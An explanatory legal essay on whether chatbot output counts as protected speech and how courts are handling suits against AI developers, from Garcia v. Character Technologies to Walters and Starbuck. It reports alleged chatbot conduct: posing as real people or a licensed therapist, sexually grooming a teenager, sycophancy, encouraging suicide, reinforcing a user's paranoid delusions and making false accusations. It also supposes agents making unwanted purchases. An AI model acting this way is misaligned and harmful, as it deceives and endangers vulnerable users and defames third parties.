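Salib agrees that a chatbot can be a tool for speech but argues that its output becomes the user's own speech only when she adopts it, for example by posting it. Until then, she is only its audience. He once asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and the poem mentioned cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain. If a friend had written the poem, the mistake would be the friend's. Salib would therefore treat a law restricting output like one restricting loudspeakers. Courts uphold such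 laws under "intermediate scrutiny" if they serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, are reasonably well tailored to it and leave people other ways to communicate.

A possible compromise is to base protection on how much the user contributed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* borrows from copyright practice and considers both the human's creative contribution and how predictably the output follows from it. A journalist who writes an opinion piece and has a chatbot tighten the prose would count as its speaker, while someone who typed one line and received an unexpected essay would have a weaker claim. Because the right would belong to the user, it is most useful to a user sued over something she published and does less for a developer whom the user is suing.

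### Does a right to receive need a speaker?

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue mainly from the rights of readers. They point out that a state could not ban Aristotle's works, even though the dead have no constitutional rights. In *Lamont*, a case about communist mail from China, the Supreme Court protected the addressee without deciding whether the foreign sender had any rights. If free speech exists partly so that citizens can weigh ideas and govern themselves, a useful argument is still valuable to them when a model produced it.

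Some supporters of protection ask readers to imagine a state law against AI output that criticizes the government. If the First Amendment did not cover output, it is hard to see what would stop such a law. Barthold compares a model under government control to the library in Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, where officials remove old books and replace them with rewritten histories. A state could alter a model faster and less visibly than it could replace books. FIRE and EFF give similar warnings.

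Opponents argue that a listener has no right to hear a sound just because she finds meaning in it. Austin and Levy imagine environmentalists who try to stop a highway by claiming a right to hear the wind in the trees. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes the same point with a falling tree, whose crash is not speech just because somebody hears it.

Both sides quote the same sentence from *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising drug prices. Volokh and his co-authors, arguing for protection, quote the part that extends it to a communication's "recipients". Austin and Levy stress the condition that comes before it, "where a speaker exists". The precedents do not settle the matter, because they all involved human communicators, and even a dead author such as Aristotle was a person who meant what he wrote.

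Salib takes a middle position. He would treat output like the speech of a foreigner abroad, who has no First Amendment rights but whom Americans may want to hear. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the government had refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. The Supreme Court acknowledged the professors' interest in hearing him but upheld the refusal because the government had a "legitimate and bona fide" reason. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court upheld a California rule that barred journalists from choosing which prisoners to interview face to face. Salib concludes that a right to listen is real but weak when no right to speak accompanies it.

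Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, thinks that *Mandel* reflects the government's unusual power over immigration. Salib replies with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court gave strong protection to a foreign union organizer facing deportation. Bridges already lived in the United States and so had speech rights of his own. That is a good answer to Sunstein, but *Mandel* still arose at the border and *Pell* in a prison, where judges usually defer to officials. *Lamont* is a harder case for Salib because the listener won. He reads it as a decision about forcing people to identify themselves as readers of propaganda. The opinion partly supports him, since the Court said it relied on the "narrow ground" that addressees had to request their mail in writing.

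The warning about censorship is a stronger objection to Austin and Levy than to Salib. If output is not speech at all, as they argue, neither the company nor its users can invoke the First Amendment to protect it. Salib doubts that a state could target particular viewpoints even in the output of a speaker without rights, because that would distort what protected listeners hear. Courts could therefore still strike down a ban on output that criticizes the government.

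But censorship can also take the form of a lawsuit, as it did in *Sullivan*. Suppose a police commissioner sues a developer because a chatbot got some details wrong while describing his conduct. Under Salib's theory, the actual-malice rule would not protect the developer, since the rule exists to avoid discouraging speakers who have rights. The commissioner could then win much more easily than Sullivan could, and developers would have a reason to keep their models from discussing public officials. Users would lose information about their government, which a right to receive information should prevent.

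The right helps a developer less against a claim by someone who was poisoned after a chatbot called a mushroom safe. Barthold would extend it by relying on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book. The ordinance did not require proof that he knew what was in the book, and the justices feared that booksellers would stock only what they had inspected, leaving the public with less to read. This is a good argument against making developers strictly liable for every answer, but a weaker one against negligence liability, because a plaintiff would have to show that the developer was careless, and the Court did not decide how much fault a state must require.

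### Protected but not immune

Lemley and Henderson wrote *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* in the same year as their paper on liability for harmful output. The two papers are consistent because the first is mainly about whether the First Amendment covers output, and the second is about whether it protects that output from liability. Output can be speech and still be defamatory. Volokh (2024) likewise argues in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that output probably has broad protection but remains subject to defamation law and the other established exceptions.

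The liability paper's reasonable-care standard for defamation conflicts with the actual-malice rule if model output has the same protection as a newspaper article.

Daniel Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sets out a version of this middle view in two posts. In the first, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), he calls the search for a human speaker a "misguided side quest". The Supreme Court protected violent video games even though the player's choices determine what happens on screen, and he concludes from this that expression only has to communicate something to be protected.

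In the second post, *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026), Lyons would allow liability for defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity. Rules on privacy, disclosure or age verification would often face only intermediate scrutiny. But he would apply strict scrutiny when the harm comes from what the chatbot said, even if the plaintiff calls the claim negligence or defective design. That test requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it, and few claims survive it. He thinks strict scrutiny would probably have defeated the suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide.

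Lyons relies on *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the father of a dead Marine sued people who had picketed the funeral with anti-gay signs. The Supreme Court ruled for the picketers regardless of which tort the father alleged, but it emphasized that the signs addressed public issues and that the picketers stood on public land. A private conversation in which a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself has neither feature, so *Snyder* does not show that strict scrutiny applies.

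Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, argues that tort law itself limits developers' liability. James (2023), in *Negligent AI Speech*, summarizes her advice that judges deciding what duties a developer owes should start by treating output like Google search results or the mass media. Defamation suits could go ahead, because the media already have a duty not to defame people. Most suits over bad advice would fail, as the mushroom pickers' suit did in *Winter*. Since this is only a starting presumption, a plaintiff could try to show that a particular chatbot was more like a doctor treating a patient than a book written for the public.

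Bambauer and Lyons would often reach the same result in a negligence case, but their reasons have different consequences. If the Constitution bars a claim, a state cannot revive it by statute, but if the claim fails only because tort law imposes no duty, the state's courts or legislature can create one. A developer could then challenge that duty under the First Amendment.

Salib's theory would allow far more liability. A negligence rule meant to prevent physical injuries has an obviously legitimate purpose, so the weak right to listen would rarely defeat it. Austin and Levy would remove the constitutional obstacle altogether. Under either theory, the plaintiff would still have to prove duty, fault and causation. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, discusses Bambauer's work alongside that of Nina Brown, a law professor who starts from the problem of fault. Brown thinks developers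 will almost never have the intent that defamation law requires, so she asks what precautions they might have to take under product-liability law instead.

### Code that runs and agents that act

All these theories assume that somebody reads the output. But a model can write code that a computer runs immediately, and an AI agent can log in to websites and buy things for its user.

Courts faced a similar question with ordinary software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a website had posted a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that code is speech because a programmer can read it and learn from it. It still upheld an order against posting the program, applying intermediate scrutiny because the law regulated what the program did on a computer. Lyons acknowledges that a plaintiff suing over a chatbot's design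 could use *Corley*, but he thinks the comparison fails when the harm comes entirely from the chatbot's words.

The same court had gone further a year earlier in *CFTC v. Vartuli*. The defendants sold software that signaled when to buy and sell currency futures, and they encouraged customers to follow the signals without question. The court held that signals used in this way were not protected speech, because they worked like commands to a machine and bypassed the customer's judgment. An AI agent that generates such a signal and places the trade itself leaves the customer even less room for judgment. The reasoning might also apply to an app that identifies a mushroom from a photograph and labels it "safe" or "poisonous". But judges would have to limit it, because cookbooks are speech even though people also follow recipes without much thought.

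If an AI agent buys something its user did not want, the user's complaint is about the purchase. The user would have the same claim if the agent had pressed a button without producing any words, and allowing the claim would not restrict anyone's access to ideas. A speech defence should therefore fail even if a court accepts that chatbot answers are fully protected.

The federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also regulates conduct, since it prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures used software to access people's Facebook accounts with their permission. The Ninth Circuit held that it broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. An AI agent that logs in to an online shop with its user's password raises the same issue of whether the user's permission is enough, and the answer does not depend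 on whether the agent's messages to the shop are speech.

An AI agent can still produce ordinary speech while carrying out a task. If it emails a false accusation to somebody's employer, the victim's claim depends on what the email says, and the usual arguments about defamation and fault apply. But if the agent broke into an account to find the employer's address, a claim over the break-in would not depend on the email's content.

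## How courts have ruled in lawsuits over chatbot output

Trial judges have begun to rule in these cases, often on motions to dismiss. A federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech but left the question open. Judges in Georgia and Delaware reached opposite results in two defamation suits, mainly because only the Georgia case had advanced to the stage of weighing evidence. Several other rulings decide only where or when a case will proceed and do not address free speech.

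| Case | Court and date | Stage | Result | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal court, Florida, May 2025 | Motion to dismiss | Most claims went forward; later settled | Whether output is speech |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | State court, Georgia, May 2025 | Summary judgment | OpenAI won | Cases with proof of harm or earlier complaints |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | State court, Delaware, July 2026 | Motion to dismiss | The claim goes forward | Whether AI output can be defamatory; whether Google was at fault |
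| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases | State court, California, February 2026 | Coordination | Twelve suits joined for joint handling | Every defence |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Federal court, California, April 2026 | Request to defer to a state case | The federal suit continues | Every defence |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | Federal court, Florida, September 2026 | Dispute over the proper court | Returned to state court | Every defence |
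| Florida State University suit | Federal court, Florida | Motion to dismiss, filed September 2026 | No ruling when the widow answered in October | Every defence |

### Whether output is speech

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters, including one modelled on a "Game of Thrones" character. His mother, Megan Garcia, told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbots had groomed him sexually and that one had falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to talk to a human. In October 2024 she sued the developer, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the technology.

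Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred all of Megan Garcia's claims because its users have a right to receive the chatbots' output. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed.

Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. A litigant can usually assert only its own rights, but courts let sellers assert the rights of customers who would lose access to what they sell. She compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of young men whom it barred from buying beer. She noted that the chatbot had no rights of its own because it is not a person.

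The company still had to show that its users were receiving speech. It compared its characters to those in video games and to people talking on social media, both of which the First Amendment covers. Conway replied that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and characters, so the company needed to show that its output communicates ideas too.

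Garcia argued that speech requires someone who intends to express something. The company answered that courts use that test for conduct, such as burning a flag, and not for words. Conway accepted this account of the test but reasoned that if courts ask whether conduct is expressive enough to resemble speech, speech itself must be expressive. Justice Barrett had doubted whether a human makes an expressive choice when a language model decides which posts to remove, and Conway thought Character.AI's output raised a similar doubt. She was therefore "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

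The comparison with Barrett's example is imperfect, because the model in her example removed other people's posts, while Character.AI's model writes text for users to read. Conway also let the company assert its listeners' rights but then looked for a human choice behind the words. That choice matters more to a speaker's rights than to the listener's right the Supreme Court recognized in *Lamont*. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis "cursory", but the company had given her little to analyze beyond its comparisons.

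Conway declined to decide at that stage whether the chatbot's outputs are protected speech. She cited another Florida judge who had declined to dismiss a claim on an unsettled question while the case was "in its infancy". Some accounts overstate her ruling. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's own lawyers, lists among its takeaways that the outputs "are not protected speech". The title of Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) also overstates the ruling, but its text reports it correctly.

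Character Technologies and Google asked for permission to appeal immediately. A federal judge can grant it when the answer to a debatable legal question might significantly shorten a case. FIRE supported the request, as did two technology industry groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025). Judge Conway denied four requests to file outside briefs, calling such briefs unhelpful, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025).

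She refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) gives two reasons: the case would continue even if the companies won the appeal, and the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations. The first reason fits the distinction between coverage and protection, since a ruling that output is speech would not by itself defeat a claim that the app should have checked users' ages.

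In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). No appeals court reviewed Conway's order before the settlement, and other judges do not have to follow it.

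### Design and content

Garcia also claimed strict product liability. Character Technologies replied that its app was a service, not a product. The rule Florida follows gives only physical examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, and courts generally refuse to treat words or ideas as products. Conway cited a case in which a mother lost her claim against the maker of a video game that had allegedly inspired a player to stab her son. *Winter*, the mushroom case, rests on the same principle.

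In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), someone hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida judge treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea it expressed.

Conway divided Garcia's complaints in the same way. She treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, did not let users exclude indecent material and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway let the product claims proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app and not "ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

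That reasoning could erase the distinction she had just drawn. Every harmful reply depends on how the chatbot was designed, so a plaintiff could recast almost any complaint about words as a complaint about design. Under a narrower rule, a complaint would count as one about design only if the company could fix the defect without changing what the chatbot says. A missing age check would clearly qualify. Human mannerisms are harder to classify, because a chatbot seems human largely through its words. Garcia alleged, for example, that many characters insisted they were real people.

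The design theory fits social media more easily than chatbots, although courts disagree about social media too. Conway cited a California state judge who thought Facebook was more like a service than a product, and a federal judge who found some features of social media platforms comparable to physical products. On Instagram, users write the posts, and Meta supplies the endless scrolling and the notifications. A judge can examine the scrolling separately because removing it wouldn't change the content of the posts.

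A chatbot's developer supplies both its features and its words. This helps plaintiffs under Section 230, because the developer cannot attribute the words to someone else. But it also makes a design claim harder to separate from a claim about content, which would matter if courts decided that output is speech. Plaintiffs' victories against social media companies over feed design therefore do not show that the same theory will work against chatbot developers.

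In California, the lawyers who asked the courts to coordinate the suits against OpenAI list several alleged design defects in ChatGPT, including its memory of personal details, its constant availability, its imitation of human empathy and its "sycophancy", or tendency to agree with users. The first two resemble Instagram's notifications, but a company cannot make a chatbot less sycophantic without changing its answers.

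On February 3, 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* brought 12 of these suits together. In one, the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine says he used ChatGPT as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that its product caused his death. The company supported coordination, while Adam's father, Matthew Raine, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy paused the cases until a judge was assigned to manage them all, and barred further challenges to the complaints during the pause. In the order, he did not consider whether the First Amendment or Section 230 protects OpenAI.

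*The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that four of the suits rely on California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. These claims are harder to prove than ordinary negligence because the plaintiffs must show deliberate conduct, which raises the question of whose state of mind counts.

A negligence claim requires a duty of care. In *Garcia*, Conway accepted that the company did not have custody of Sewell in the way a hospital has custody of a patient. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it. Garcia's allegation that the defendants knew the dangers when they released the app was enough to support such a duty. In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit applied California law and refused to impose a duty on the publisher, so the outcome of a suit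 could depend on where it is filed.

Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the chatbots' messages went to Sewell and not to his mother. She allowed a claim under Florida's law against deceptive business practices, based on characters that allegedly posed as real people and mental health professionals.

Florida has brought a consumer-protection suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September 2026, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether the state's claims can succeed.

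### Fault for false accusations

In 2023 a journalist repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that Mark Walters, who hosts a radio show about gun rights, had defrauded the group and embezzled its money. ABA Journal reports that Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted OpenAI summary judgment in Walters's lawsuit on May 19, 2025. Summary judgment ends a case without a trial after both sides have had a chance to gather evidence.

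The judge gave three reasons, each enough to defeat the claim. One, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as "actual facts". The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. Henderson et al.'s view of warnings suggests that this reasoning would help a developer less if the user believed the chatbot anyway.

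Cason also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Goldman reports in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Cason treated Walters as a public figure for this dispute, so he had to prove actual malice. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it sometimes made things up. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to prevent such errors and warn users about them, and Walters did not rebut this. Cason found that he had not even shown negligence, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

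Her last reason was that Walters had suffered no harm, as he admitted under questioning. The decision is therefore of little help in a case where a private person loses a job because an employer believed a chatbot.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly made between August and October 2025, including that he had been accused of raping a minor and convicted of assault. Google did not argue that any of the statements were true. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case on July 24, 2026.

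Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams pointed out that the Georgia judge had ruled after evidence was gathered, which had not yet happened in the Delaware case. At this stage, a Delaware lawsuit can proceed if the plaintiff could conceivably win, a lower standard than federal courts apply. Google said its AI tools came with warnings, but the complaint did not mention any, and Adams did not know how they were worded or who had seen them. Delaware law also does not require proof that anyone believed the accusation.

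Unlike Walters, Starbuck says he complained to the developer before the chatbot made the statements he sued over. He says he complained to Google on X in December 2023 and February 2024. He then wrote to its legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and the first statement in his lawsuit dates from August 14. Adams had not seen the letters, but she reasoned that they might have listed the same false statements and reached the employees responsible for the AI's output, who then did nothing. That would matter because actual malice depends on what those employees knew. In *Walters*, there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect the false answer.

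Starbuck's other evidence is weaker. He says Google's AI generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that its engineers had deliberately biased it against people like him. Google objected that he could not claim the chatbot habitually produced falsehoods and then rely on its output as evidence. Adams called the theory "sensational" but declined to rule out that the statements were true. However, the chatbot generated them in the same way as its accusations against Starbuck, so they will prove little unless Google's records or employees confirm them. Starbuck will eventually need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice.

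The two decisions are therefore compatible. *Walters* shows how a developer can win once it has presented evidence of its precautions, and *Starbuck* shows that a plaintiff who alleges repeated complaints may get far enough to demand the developer's evidence. Neither establishes how defamation law applies to AI in general. Google assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on that question. Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta won't answer it either, because he dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

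### Violence by users

A developer can more easily deny responsibility when a user attacks someone else, because the user's decision comes between the output and the injury. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut after talking with ChatGPT for hundreds of hours. The chatbot had allegedly reinforced his belief that his family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. One suit in California state court concerns his mother's death, and a federal suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns his own.

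OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because of the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg, who also decided *Bouck*, refused on April 13, 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He doubted that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. He explained that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about self-harm and about violence toward others. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT's replies were speech.

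The First Amendment defence has come up in a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A woman whose husband died in the attack alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI moved to dismiss in September 2026, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she replied in October that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* that a survivor has separately sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies.

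The widow can cite Conway's order in *Garcia* to argue that the developer owed a duty of care. Under the Florida rule Conway applied, a company that creates a general risk it can control owes a duty even if it did not foresee the particular injury. But the person harmed in *Garcia*, Sewell, was the user, and a judge may be less willing to hold a developer responsible for a user's crime against strangers.

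OpenAI could also cite *Taamneh*, in which the social media companies had offered ISIS only the same service as everyone else. Conway distinguished that case when she let Garcia pursue Google for aiding Character Technologies, because Google had allegedly tailored its computing services to that company's needs. ChatGPT is open to the public, as Twitter was, but it writes a new answer to each user's question, which the widow could argue is closer to individual help.

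If the judge treats ChatGPT's answers as speech, the widow will have trouble using the exceptions for incitement and criminal speech, because both depend largely on what OpenAI intended or knew. A claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone to the danger would avoid part of this problem, because it would be based on the company's silence rather than on anything ChatGPT told the gunman. She would still have to show that OpenAI had a duty to warn and that a warning could have prevented the attack.
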